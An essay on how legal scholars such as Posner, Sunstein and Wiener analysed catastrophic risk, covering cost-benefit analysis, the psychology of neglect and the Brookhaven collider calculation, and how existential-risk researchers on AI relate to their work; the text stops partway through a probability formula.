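# How legal scholars analysed catastrophic risk, and what researchers on existential risk from AI took from them

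## The legal scholarship on catastrophe and how to recognise its influence

A catastrophic risk is one whose worst case would kill a large part of humanity or end advanced civilisation. Examples include the impact of a very large asteroid and an engineered pathogen that no vaccine can stop. From the mid-1990s a handful of American legal scholars, above all Richard Posner, Cass Sunstein and Jonathan Wiener, worked on how a government should treat such risks: how much to spend on them, what to forbid because of them, and when to leave them alone. From about 2000 the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky led a separate line of research on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential, and they came to regard artificial intelligence as a leading source of it. The two groups wrote about many of the same problems, but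 it is hard to establish whether the researchers on AI learned anything from the legal scholars, since anyone who thinks about rare disasters for long enough will arrive at some of the same ideas.

### Risk regulation and cost-benefit analysis

Risk regulation is the part of government that sets rules on hazards. These rules determine how much soot a power station may emit, which drugs a company may sell, and how an operator must build and run a reactor. Regulators can rarely eliminate a hazard at an acceptable cost, so they need a way to decide how much safety is enough. US federal agencies rely on cost-benefit analysis, which compares a measure's benefits with its costs, both expressed in money.

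Presidents imposed the general requirement by executive order. Ronald Reagan's order of 1981 barred agencies, as far as the law allowed, from regulating unless the benefits to society outweighed the costs. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866. Drawing on her time at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), McCabe (2026) explains in *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* that Clinton's order also makes agencies consider effects that they cannot easily quantify. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, reviews the analyses and tells agencies how to do them in Circular A-4, issued in 2003. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023, and the Trump administration withdrew the new version early in 2025.

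Agencies have always followed the orders less consistently than the orders suggest. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, points out that many analyses of major rules lack reasonably complete estimates, and some give no figures for benefits at all. Congress can also tell an agency to decide on other grounds. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the EPA sets its standards under the Clean Air Act without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health. The system has also weakened recently. Clinton's order is still in force, but Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, describe a 2025 order that makes agencies repeal ten rules for each new one and offset its costs, a test in which benefits hardly count. In January 2026 the EPA went further and stopped putting money values on the health benefits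 of certain air pollution rules.

The three scholars knew of none of this when they wrote. At the time, the method had a political reputation. Fraas and colleagues note that some of its early supporters in the Reagan administration had wanted to use it to fight the regulatory state.

### Posner, Sunstein and Wiener

Richard Posner was a federal appeals judge in Chicago and a founder of law and economics, a school that judges legal rules by their economic effects and has often been wary of regulation. It is therefore surprising that his *Catastrophe* (2004), which applies cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, particle-accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism, concludes that governments should do more about all four. Posner wanted to correct the neglect of these hazards, which he described as "too weird for most people to take seriously" in a talk at the research institute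 Resources for the Future, *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005). He also wanted his own profession to do more, and did not think scientists could control the risks alone. In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he complained that law was contributing little and that the social sciences, with the partial exception of economics, were doing no better.

The book's weaknesses bear on how much later writers could have taken from it. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, found the case for more attention persuasive but thought that Posner had developed his general framework thinly and applied it unevenly. Posner's threshold for a catastrophe is also inconsistent. In the book, the influenza of 1918, which killed at least 20 million people, is too small to count. A year after the Indian Ocean tsunami, in *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, a column for Project Syndicate,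 he listed it among the catastrophic risks. The book also discusses artificially intelligent machines that might attack or enslave people, but Posner set them aside because he thought the danger needed decades of further scientific advance.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Chicago and later at Harvard, started from the opposite worry, that frightened people demand bad rules. *Laws of Fear* (2005) attacks strong versions of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. Sunstein argued that precautions carry risks too, so a rule against taking risks forbids everything, including the precautions themselves. He returned to public fear with the economist Richard Zeckhauser in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2009). But he also argued, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), that people fail to appreciate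 the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. To correct for this, he proposed two narrower precautionary principles, one for catastrophic harm and one for irreversible harm. *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) is the book-length version. From 2009 to 2012 he ran the office within OMB that reviews federal regulations.

Jonathan Wiener, of Duke University, wanted regulators to stop looking at one danger at a time. *Risk versus Risk* (1995), which he edited with the policy scholar John Graham, is about cases in which reducing one risk creates or increases another. (Graham later held the post that Sunstein would hold after him, and Circular A-4 appeared while Graham held it.) Wiener's second theme grew out of his review of Posner's *Catastrophe* (Wiener 2005). In the "tragedy of the commons", users ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, by each taking a little too much. Wiener observed that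 overuse at least gives warning, through rising prices for instance, and that societies often respond in time. A rare catastrophe may come with no warning, and he called this neglected problem the "tragedy of the uncommons".

Readers usually meet the phrase in Wiener's *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), where he explains it as the misperception and mismanagement of rare catastrophic risks and argues that the inability to learn from experience is the best case for early precaution. Someone writing about AI in 2014 could not have cited that article but could have cited the review, although a book review in a policy journal is easy to miss.

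### The research on existential risk

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Bostrom published his founding paper on existential risk in 2002 and set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford three years later. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about AI to a wide readership. In the years that followed, research on AI governance, which asks how states, companies and international bodies should steer the development of AI, developed partly around the Oxford institute. These researchers came mostly from philosophy, computing and, later, political science. Few were lawyers, and they did not start from the rules on soot and reactors.

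Some researchers on existential risk also had contact with the legal scholars. Posner's chapter *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008) appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković and to which Yudkowsky contributed. Wiener gave a public lecture, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. At least some researchers therefore had access to the work, and Bostrom almost certainly knew of Posner. These connections don't show that the researchers used the legal scholars' arguments.

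### Four concepts

**Expected value** is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, supposes a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century on average, which comes to 2,500 deaths a year. This is the figure to compare with the annual cost of protection. By that measure, Posner judged that sirens and public education were well worth buying, but that moving people away from the coast would cost more than it saved in most places. Small annual probabilities also add up over time. In his 2008 chapter, Posner calculated from an official estimate of 0.33 percent a year that New Orleans had an almost 10 percent chance of flooding over thirty years.

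**Discounting** reduces the value of future costs and benefits to make them comparable with present ones. OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* confirms that Circular A-4 requires analysts to use rates of both 3 and 7 percent. A loss of $1 million a hundred years from now is valued today at about $52,000 at 3 percent and about $1,150 at 7 percent. When most possible victims are not yet born, the choice of rate can determine the result of the analysis before anyone examines the danger.

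The **value of a statistical life** is what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to avoid one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses that figure for 2025; its figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The value does not measure what a particular person is worth or the price at which anyone would give up their life. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* notes that Circular A-4 mentions academic studies with estimates from $1 million to $10 million.

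The last distinction is between **risk and Knightian uncertainty**, named after the economist Frank Knight. People face risk when they can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, and Knightian uncertainty when they can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. If a fair die costs you $600 whenever it lands on six, your expected loss is $100 a throw. If someone has loaded the die and you don't know how, your expected loss could be anything from nothing to $600. Posner's cases include both kinds. Astronomers can estimate from craters and tracked orbits that a ten-kilometre asteroid strikes every 50 to 100 million years, but Posner declined to give a probability for abrupt climate change. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it resembles the asteroid case or the climate case.

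### How to tell influence from coincidence

One argument from the legal scholars is Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis, which divides present spending on a risk by the loss that could result, to find the probability that the spending implies. A later text on how much to spend on AI safety has *engaged* this argument if its author cites it and uses or disputes it. The text has *rederived* the argument if its author reaches it without citing it, and *bypassed* it if its author answers the question in some other way.

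A fair test of whether a text engages with a work it cites is whether removing the citation would also remove a premise, a number or an objection. A footnote that lists Posner among people who have written about human extinction fails this test, although it does show that the author knew of him, which makes any later resemblance look less independent. It also matters whether a text engages with a particular scholar or only with the wider field. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposes an amendment to Circular A-4 that would guide agencies on policies that affect catastrophic and existential risks. The paper clearly engages with American risk regulation, but it engages with Posner or Sunstein only if its case depends partly on one of their arguments.

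Showing that a text has rederived an argument requires a close match in the reasoning, including at least one step that the author would not have picked up anywhere else. Multiplying a small probability by a huge loss is not evidence, since any economics student can do it. A remark that people judge dangers by how easily examples come to mind is not evidence either, because the idea comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whom lawyers and researchers on AI were both reading. Dividing a safety budget by the value of the future to get an implied probability would be much better evidence. Even then, if the text cites no source, the author may have read the argument years earlier and forgotten where.

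Showing that a text bypassed an argument takes the most reading, because the text must raise the question and the argument must appear nowhere in it. A text that never raises the question belongs in none of the three groups. For early AI governance texts, reference lists are a quick place to start, but a missing name doesn't show whether the author rederived the argument or did without it. Bypassing an argument is not necessarily a fault, since the author may have had a better one. Each label applies to a single argument, so the same paper can engage Sunstein on precaution and bypass Wiener on side effects.

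### The steps of the analysis

An official with a catastrophic risk on the desk would have six things to do, and the scholars' work divides among them roughly like this:

1. Notice the risk, although it has never happened. Posner and Wiener both tried to explain why governments fail here.
2. Weigh prevention against the expected loss, which means putting a value on the lives at stake. This is the core of Posner's book, and cost-benefit estimates of existential risk from AI belong to the same step.
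3. Choose a rule for the case in which nobody can supply a probability. Sunstein wrote his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle partly for this.
4. Decide whether to act now or wait. Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle treats early action as paying to keep a later choice open.
5. Check what the precaution may make worse, as Graham and Wiener insisted.
6. Give the work to an institution. Posner's proposals included a catastrophe-risk review for new science projects and an international agency for bioweapons.

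## Noticing a catastrophe that has never happened

Garrett Hardin, the biologist who made the "tragedy of the commons" famous in 1968, expected the users of a shared resource to ruin it. Wiener thought this too gloomy, since scarcity is a warning that societies can act on. They have done so even for the whole atmosphere, by phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol. Hardin's tragedy happens mainly where nobody acts on the warning, as in many badly governed forests and fisheries.

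The "uncommons" lack such signals. People cannot feel the risk of a large asteroid impact getting worse, and the impact itself may leave no time to respond. Asteroid impacts and climate shifts are easier to study than some other uncommons because past ones left traces. Experts know only from theory about the "strangelet" accident, in which a particle accelerator creates a speck of exotic matter that converts the Earth into a small dense lump. Most of them consider it vanishingly unlikely, according to Parson.

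People can act on theory without waiting for an accident, though. The laboratories at Brookhaven and CERN had groups assess the strangelet risk around 2000. A lack of experience therefore can't fully explain why officials and the public fail to act on dangers that specialists have already described.

### Posner's psychological and political obstacles

Posner attributed much of the failure to notice such catastrophes to people's difficulty with probability. In *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review of his book for Issues in Science and Technology, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff stressed that Posner thought people could picture these disasters, which films had shown them many times, but had trouble with the odds, especially where no historical record supplies a frequency. At his 2005 talk for Resources for the Future, Posner also spoke of an "imagination cost", and said that people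 begin to grasp losses on this scale only when they see them, as they had just seen the tsunami. The two remarks are consistent if films help people picture a disaster but do little to convince them that it could happen.

*Anti-Prognostication* (Stone 2005) collects the other psychological explanations in Posner's book. One is ignorance of science. Posner cited surveys finding that only a third of American adults knew what a molecule was and that 39 percent thought astrology scientific. Another is gratitude for the good science has done, which leads people to overrate its benefits and makes them reluctant to see its dangers. Posner also thought that people stop listening after enough false alarms. In 1991, for example, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned on television that burning oil fields in the Gulf could cause crop failures like those of 1816, the "year without a summer", but no such failures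 followed.

Ignorance of science is the weakest of these explanations, because people who knew the science have made the same mistake. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Leo Szilard suggested using a nuclear chain reaction to build weapons. Fermi thought the possibility too remote to be worth investigating. The false-alarm explanation is better, but it leaves a difficult choice, because a warning system that never raises a false alarm will also miss some real disasters. Wiener takes this point from Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005), a history of failed societies.

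Stone also noticed that these psychological explanations were out of character for Posner, who had earlier defended economists' assumption that people are rational and had written that rats are at least as rational as humans. By attributing the neglect of catastrophic risk to errors of judgement, Posner conceded a good deal to the behavioural economists he had criticised.

Posner also gave political reasons for the neglect of catastrophic risks. In his 2006 article on the tsunami, he pointed out that politicians serve short terms. A disaster that strikes once a century on average has only about a 4 percent chance of striking within any four years, so a minister who does nothing will usually get away with it. Officials also have limited attention and ignore risks that fall below some threshold. When a risk is global, small and poor countries may leave the precautions to large and rich ones.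 These obstacles would remain even if everyone understood the probabilities perfectly, so I expect them to outlast any improvement in science teaching.

Better teaching would leave the politicians' incentives exactly as they were.

### Availability and the neglect of probability

Sunstein built his account on the availability heuristic, Tversky and Kahneman's term for judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. More English words have R as their third letter than begin with it, but most people guess the reverse because words are easier to recall by their first letter. In *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* (2006), Sunstein uses the heuristic to help explain why people fear some risks and overlook others. They notice a hazard with a recent, well-known example whatever its real size, but hardly notice one with no example.

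Yudkowsky cites research from 1962 by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated the floods they remembered as the upper limit of what could happen. Later work by Burton, Kates and White found that dams and levees made floods rarer, but people felt safe and took fewer precautions. Each remaining flood then did so much more harm that average yearly damage rose. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to human extinction, which nobody remembers because it has never happened. The closest humanity has come may be the Toba eruption of about 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand people alive but predates written records.

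Sunstein's other idea, "probability neglect", works in the opposite direction. People with a frightening outcome in mind attend to how bad it would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. He and Zeckhauser describe an experiment in which people said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the cancer was described vividly, people offered no more to remove a risk ten times as large. In another experiment, people wanted the same payment to accept a 1 percent chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain one. Their chapter *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* concludes that when a dreaded loss is very improbable, people "tilt toward excess action".

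Wiener's review raised a difficulty for Posner by citing Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and other psychologists, who had found that people sometimes neglect routine risks and overstate rare, dreaded ones. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, which Yudkowsky also reports, people estimated the number of deaths from various causes. They greatly overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. For instance, they thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which actually killed about sixteen times as many. In a follow-up, the errors closely matched how much two newspapers covered each cause, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89.

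Posner's and Slovic's findings may both be true if they were describing different kinds of rare event. A murder or a tornado is rare for any one person, but it happens somewhere every week and newspapers report it. An event that has never happened gets no such coverage. People may therefore overreact to rare events that they hear about and ignore those that they don't.

Asteroids don't fit this reconciliation neatly. Millions of people have watched an asteroid destroy a city on screen, but they did not then demand excessive spending on telescopes. Vividness seems to cause fear only when people also believe the event is real. If an official warning or a near miss convinced them, neglect could quickly turn into overreaction, and Wiener worried that a hasty precaution might cause a different catastrophe.

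### How people value mass death

Noticing a risk is of little use if a billion deaths feel much like a million. Wiener called this "mass numbing", an idea based largely on experiments by Slovic and his colleagues. In 1997 Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic, Johnson and Friedrich asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000 lives. When it killed 290,000, the median answer was 100,000. The implied value of saving one life fell from about $1,100 to $100 because more people were dying.

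Yudkowsky reports another experiment by Slovic and colleagues, from 2002, on support for airport safety equipment. One group, told that the equipment would save 150 lives, rated their support at 10.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 20. A different group, told that it would save 98 percent of 150 lives, which is three fewer, gave an average of 13.6. Saving 98 percent sounds nearly perfect, while 150 lives is hard to judge on its own.

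Yudkowsky describes the general pattern as logarithmic. On such a scale, going from 10 million deaths to 100 million adds no more to people's concern than going from 10 deaths to 100. Similarly, when Carson and Mitchell raised the stated death rate from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, the amount people said they would pay to avoid the risk rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

These experiments are hard to apply to extinction. The payments were hypothetical, and even the largest death tolls were a tiny fraction of the world's population. The airport result could even suggest the opposite, since preventing extinction saves 100 percent of people, which should sound very good. Yudkowsky himself said in 2008 that nobody had yet run experiments on the psychology of existential risk.

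Schubert, Caviola and Faber described their studies in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), which had 2,507 participants drawn from the American public, the British public and British students. They used a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit had made famous. Participants considered a world with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit, whose version had 99 percent dying, thought the step to extinction was far worse because it also removes every future generation.

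Most participants disagreed with him. They thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but in the basic version only about a quarter judged the step from 80 to 100 percent to be the greater one. The share rose when the species was zebras, when humanity died out through sterilisation with nobody killed, and when the researchers asked participants to think about the long-term consequences. When told that survivors would build a far better world, about three-quarters of participants chose the step to extinction.

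Numbing does not explain this very well, because the participants cared about the deaths. Most of them left out the future. The effect of the prompts suggests that some had not thought of it. But someone who has thought of it may still believe that never being born wrongs nobody, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a mistake. The experiment therefore helps explain why researchers on existential risk treat extinction as a special case and most people don't, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

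### Liability when nobody survives

Wiener's lecture at Cambridge also named "underdeterrence" among the causes of neglect. Much of the law prevents harm by making people pay for it afterwards. A company that expects to pay for an explosion has a reason to maintain its boilers. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so liability deters the largest disasters least. A company with $1 billion that risks causing $1 trillion in damage could pay for only a thousandth of the harm. If the disaster kills everybody, there will be nobody left to sue and no court to hear the case.

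Someone who might destroy the world still has a reason to be careful, because he lives in it. Yudkowsky opens his chapter with this thought and infers that if humanity destroys the Earth, it will probably do so by mistake. But self-preservation only partly substitutes for liability. A developer who weighs only his own death against a large fortune ignores several billion other deaths, which liability is meant to make him take into account.

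When people survive a disaster, courts may overestimate how foreseeable it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) gave participants the facts of a real case about a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge, which might become blocked and cause a flood. The city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood exceeded 10 percent. Among participants who knew only what the city had known, 76 percent thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Among those who also learned that the flood had happened, 57 percent found the city negligent. Telling another group to avoid hindsight made no difference. Hindsight may therefore make people liable for ordinary accidents they could hardly have foreseen, but it does nothing to deter them from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on it.

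### Whether experts worry more than the public

In disputes over risk, the public is usually more worried than the experts. Wiener suggested that the reverse is true of rare catastrophes, because the public has no experience of them to cause alarm. Artificial intelligence is a good test of this idea, provided that general worry about AI is distinguished from worry about extinction.

AI experts are less worried about AI in general than the public is. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Among the public, 51 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts. 56 percent of the public and 25 percent of the experts were extremely or very concerned that AI would lead to job losses. A little over half of each group feared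 that the government would do too little to regulate AI.

This is consistent with Wiener's view. He expected the public to worry more about dangers that people have met or read about, and lost jobs and faked videos are such dangers. Testing his claim about rare catastrophes requires asking people about extinction, and the evidence on that is much less clear.

In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes that bad. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In YouGov polls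 between 2023 and 2025, roughly four in ten Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race.

YouGov's four in ten can't be compared directly with the researchers' 38 to 51 percent, because YouGov asked about concern and Grace asked for a probability. Someone who thinks extinction has a 1 percent chance may be more concerned about it than someone who thinks it has a 10 percent chance. These surveys therefore don't settle Wiener's claim about extinction, though they are evidence that the public is not oblivious to the risk. Whether his claim holds may also depend on who counts as an expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3 percent chance, while the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predicting events, gave it about 0.4 percent.

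Experts who do worry more may still fail to persuade anyone. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models an expert who cares only about the welfare of society and advises people who each contribute to a shared harm, such as pollution. They cannot check the advice, and they know the expert has a reason to exaggerate, because the expert wants them to cut back further than suits them individually. In the model, they ignore the advice altogether when there are many contributors or the damage is mild. Extinction is not mild, so the model can explain why people neglect it only by the number of contributors. It therefore fits carbon emissions, to which billions of people contribute, better than it fits the most powerful AI systems, which only a few companies build.

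### Yudkowsky's chapter on biases

Yudkowsky asked in his chapter why more people weren't doing something about existential risks, the same question Posner and Wiener had asked. He could have used their answers, since his draft is dated August 2006, later than *Catastrophe*, *Laws of Fear* and Wiener's review, and the finished chapter appeared in the same volume as one by Posner. Yet his reference list includes nothing by Posner, Sunstein or Wiener. It consists mostly of psychology, with Kahneman, Tversky and Slovic prominent. Legal questions come in only through two references on hindsight bias, one of them the drawbridge experiment.

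Some of Yudkowsky's explanations look very like Posner's. Both men thought that the benefits of a technology blind people to its dangers. Yudkowsky gave himself as an example, because he had expected more from artificial intelligence than from any other technology and at first felt no anxiety about it. He took the general point from experiments by Finucane and colleagues (2000), who found that telling people about a technology's benefits lowered their estimate of its risks. Both men also wrote about the influence of science fiction, where Yudkowsky referred to Bostrom's "good-story bias", which Bostrom had published before Posner's book. Yudkowsky wrote about numbing several years before Wiener's 2016 article.

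Yudkowsky had another source for each of these steps, so the resemblances do not establish that he took anything from the legal scholars. He and they had been reading the same psychologists. The chapter does not cover politics or liability, and has no argument about short terms of office, free-riding governments or companies that can't pay for the damage they cause.

Yudkowsky also had a social explanation, the bystander effect. Latané and Darley (1969) let smoke into a room where participants were sitting. Of those sitting alone, 75 percent reported it. When three unsuspecting participants sat together, someone reported it only 38 percent of the time, and a participant sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10 percent of the time. Each person sees that the others look calm and concludes that nothing is wrong. Posner's free-riding governments, by contrast, know about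 the danger and hope that someone else will pay. A treaty to share costs might persuade those governments to act, but it would do little for people who don't yet believe there is a danger.

Yudkowsky also warned his readers against relying too much on psychology, and the same warning applies to the lawyers. A risk that people neglect for bad reasons may still be negligible. Estimating the chance of an asteroid strike requires studying asteroids. Wiener saw a practical difficulty, which is that the number of catastrophes one can imagine grows without limit as one considers lower probabilities. Dismissing most of them as unreal would repeat the neglect that Posner had complained about. Wiener proposed asking whether the expected loss from each one justified the cost of preventing it.

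## Weighing prevention against the expected loss

Posner compared the expected yearly loss from tsunamis with the yearly cost of prevention, and the same comparison ought to work for any catastrophe. For human extinction, both the loss and its probability are very hard to estimate, but Posner put numbers on them anyway. According to Wiener, Posner called his figure for the benefits of a particle accelerator a "wild guess". Posner still thought the method "invaluable in cutting through the psychological and political fogs" around such risks.

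### The price of extinction

Posner started with the 6 billion people alive when he wrote, doubled the number to allow for future generations, and valued each life at $50,000:

12 billion × $50,000 = $600 trillion

Posner called the doubling a crude adjustment, but he had tried the alternatives. Discounting makes later generations count for almost nothing. Stone repeats an example that Posner took from Parfit, in which a discount rate of 5 percent a year makes one death next year count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Counting everyone equally has the opposite problem. The physicist Adrian Kent estimated that 100 quadrillion people might live before the expanding Sun burns the Earth. At $50,000 each, their lives would be worth $5 sextillion, and a 1 in 10 million annual risk of losing them would justify spending $500 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. Posner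 admitted that he did not know how much weight remote descendants deserve. Shulman and Thornley later argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports far more spending on catastrophes, including AI disasters, without special concern for the distant future.

Posner's figure of $50,000 a life is harder to defend than the doubling. He accepted that studies of American workers put the value of a statistical life at about $7 million. According to the Harvard Crimson, one reason he did not multiply that by 6 billion was that workers in poor countries accept more danger for less pay. But this lowers the figure only to about $1.5 million, Wiener's rough estimate of a world average. The remaining thirtyfold cut came from Posner's belief that people will pay almost nothing to avoid a very unlikely death. Someone would pay 70 cents to remove a 1-in-10-million chance of dying if a life is valued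 at $7 million, but only half a cent if it is valued at $50,000.

Posner proposed cutting the price per unit of risk about a hundredfold once the risk fell below one in a million. Parson thought this the strangest proposal in the book, because the standard method already allows for people paying less to avoid a smaller risk, without changing the price per unit. Posner pointed out that the studies don't cover such small risks. Parson replied that they hardly could, because even at $5 million a life people would pay a few dollars at most to avoid them, and that a gap in the studies is no evidence of a lower value.

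Posner also argued, by analogy with large risks, that people might demand less money per unit of risk when the risk is tiny. Someone who accepts $7,000 to run a 1-in-1,000 risk of death will want far more than 167 times as much to play Russian roulette, although the risk is only about 167 times as great. Parson answered that the theory behind the Russian roulette case also implies a floor. Below a risk of roughly 1 in 1,000, the price per unit of risk, and so the value of life, should stay about the same however small the risk becomes.

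The cut also makes a smaller disaster count as a larger loss than extinction in Posner's own figures. He considered a two-kilometre asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people, and valued those lives at $2 million each because the risk of such a strike is above one in a million. The loss comes to $3 quadrillion, five times the loss he assigned to extinction. By these figures, if the two events were equally likely, it would be worth paying more to prevent the deaths of a quarter of humanity than to prevent extinction.

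Stone raised the more basic doubt that if everybody died at once and without warning, there might be no loss, because nobody would be left to bear it. But people put a price on a risk beforehand, and those alive now can want to avoid extinction whether or not anyone survives to regret it. Wiener objected that the total leaves out the value of there being a humanity at all, which no multiplication can supply. He borrowed a joke about attempts to price the whole of nature, which called the result a "serious underestimate of infinity".

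According to Wiener, Posner accepted that economic theory does not support the $50,000 figure, and that people may be mistaken when they ignore small risks. He used the figure to show that the case for precautions holds even at a clearly low value. This reasoning works when the calculation favours precaution, since a higher value would only strengthen the result. But when the calculation comes out against precaution, that may be only because the value is so low.

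### The Brookhaven collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. Posner assumed it would operate for ten years. It cost $600 million to build and about $130 million a year to run, and he guessed that its scientific benefits were worth $250 million a year.

At a discount rate of 3 percent, $1 a year for ten years is worth $8.53 today. The running costs therefore come to $1.1 billion, which makes the total cost $1.7 billion, and the benefits come to $2.1 billion. If there is no risk of destroying the Earth, the collider is worth about $400 million more than it costs.

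Posner then assumed a 1-in-10-million chance each year of a strangelet accident. Multiplying that chance by $600 trillion gives an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the ten years. Including this loss, the collider costs $2.2 billion against benefits of $2.1 billion, which turns Posner's gain of about $400 million into a loss of about $100 million.

The probability could easily have been a different one. The CERN group's upper bound was 1 in 500 million a year. The Brookhaven group's was 1 in 500,000, with 1 in 500 billion on one alternative set of assumptions. Rerunning the calculation without rounding at each step gives these results:

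| Annual risk | Expected loss per year | Expected loss over ten years, discounted | Net value of the collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | +$424 million |
| 1 in 500 billion | $1,200 | $10,000 | +$424 million |
| 1 in 500 million | $1.2 million | $10 million | +$413 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $60 million | $512 million | −$88 million |
| 1 in 500,000 | $1.2 billion | $10.2 billion | −$9.8 billion |

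The collider breaks even if the probability of disaster is about 1 in 12 million, so the probability Posner assumed was only just high enough to make it a net loss. Parson traced that assumption to an interpolation between CERN's bound and a figure of 1 in 5 million in an early draft of the Brookhaven study. The simple average of those two is almost exactly 1 in 10 million. The Brookhaven group later revised its figure to 1 in 500,000. Averaging the revised figure with CERN's bound would have given about 1 in a million, and a net loss of $4.7 billion.

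These bounds are also upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. The groups derived them from the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Moon and other bodies for billions of years without turning them into strange matter. A bound of 1 in 500,000 means that this record can't rule out a risk that large. Most physicists thought, on theoretical grounds, that the true risk was far smaller. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report on Posner's March 2005 talk, complained that he quoted the 1 in 500,000 without adding that later calculations had produced a much lower risk.

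The result depends as much on the value assigned to a life as on the probability of disaster. At the government's usual value of $7 million each, the lives of the 6 billion people then alive come to $42 quadrillion. Even with CERN's probability of 1 in 500 million, the expected loss is then $84 million a year, and the collider's net value falls to about −$290 million. With the same probability and Posner's cautious value of life, the net value is positive.

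The estimate of the benefits is no more certain. If they were worth $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider would merely break even before counting any risk, and Posner later said that the true figure might be close to zero or even negative. He based this partly on what he called a modest version of the precautionary principle. He thought that further increases in consumption in rich countries add little to people's happiness, so they are unlikely to outweigh any increase in catastrophic risk. Parson found this plausible but couldn't tell where in the book Posner was using it.

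Stone reports that Posner took the calculation as an argument for closing the collider, at least temporarily. Posner's own numbers imply that it should not have been built, but they favour keeping it open. It had already been running for four years, and closing it would not have recovered the $600 million it cost to build. Each further year brought $250 million in benefits, against $130 million in running costs and $60 million in expected loss, for a net gain of $60 million.

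The four safe years barely changed the estimate of the risk. Posner contrasted them with stepping on a suspected land mine. Someone who thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an explosion learns a good deal by stepping on it and surviving. Stone objected that, by Bayes' theorem, four years without a disaster must lower the estimate at least slightly. He is right, but the effect is tiny. Someone who initially thought that no risk and a risk of 1 in 10 million a year were equally likely would, after four safe years, be 49.99999 percent confident that the risk existed, down from 50 percent.

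Brookhaven was also planning an upgrade that would produce up to forty times as many collisions, and Posner gave up on a precise answer for it. He recommended a "tolerable windows" approach, which means finding a range of spending that is neither grossly too little nor grossly too much. He concluded that the laboratory should postpone the upgrade while physicists learned more.

Parson doubted that anyone would use arithmetic to decide whether a collider's risk is acceptable. The only way to limit the risk is to stop or restrict a branch of physics, and people disagree about that because they disagree about how much the pursuit of knowledge matters. He expected them to decide on that basis and produce the numbers afterwards. But he thought the exercise forces people to ask what a collider is for, and that it treats science that spends public money and imposes public risks as a matter of public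 concern.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

The physicists had no record of strangelet accidents to count, so their figures rested entirely on arguments. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an estimate of this kind is only the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The full probability has to include the case in which it is not. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

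P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

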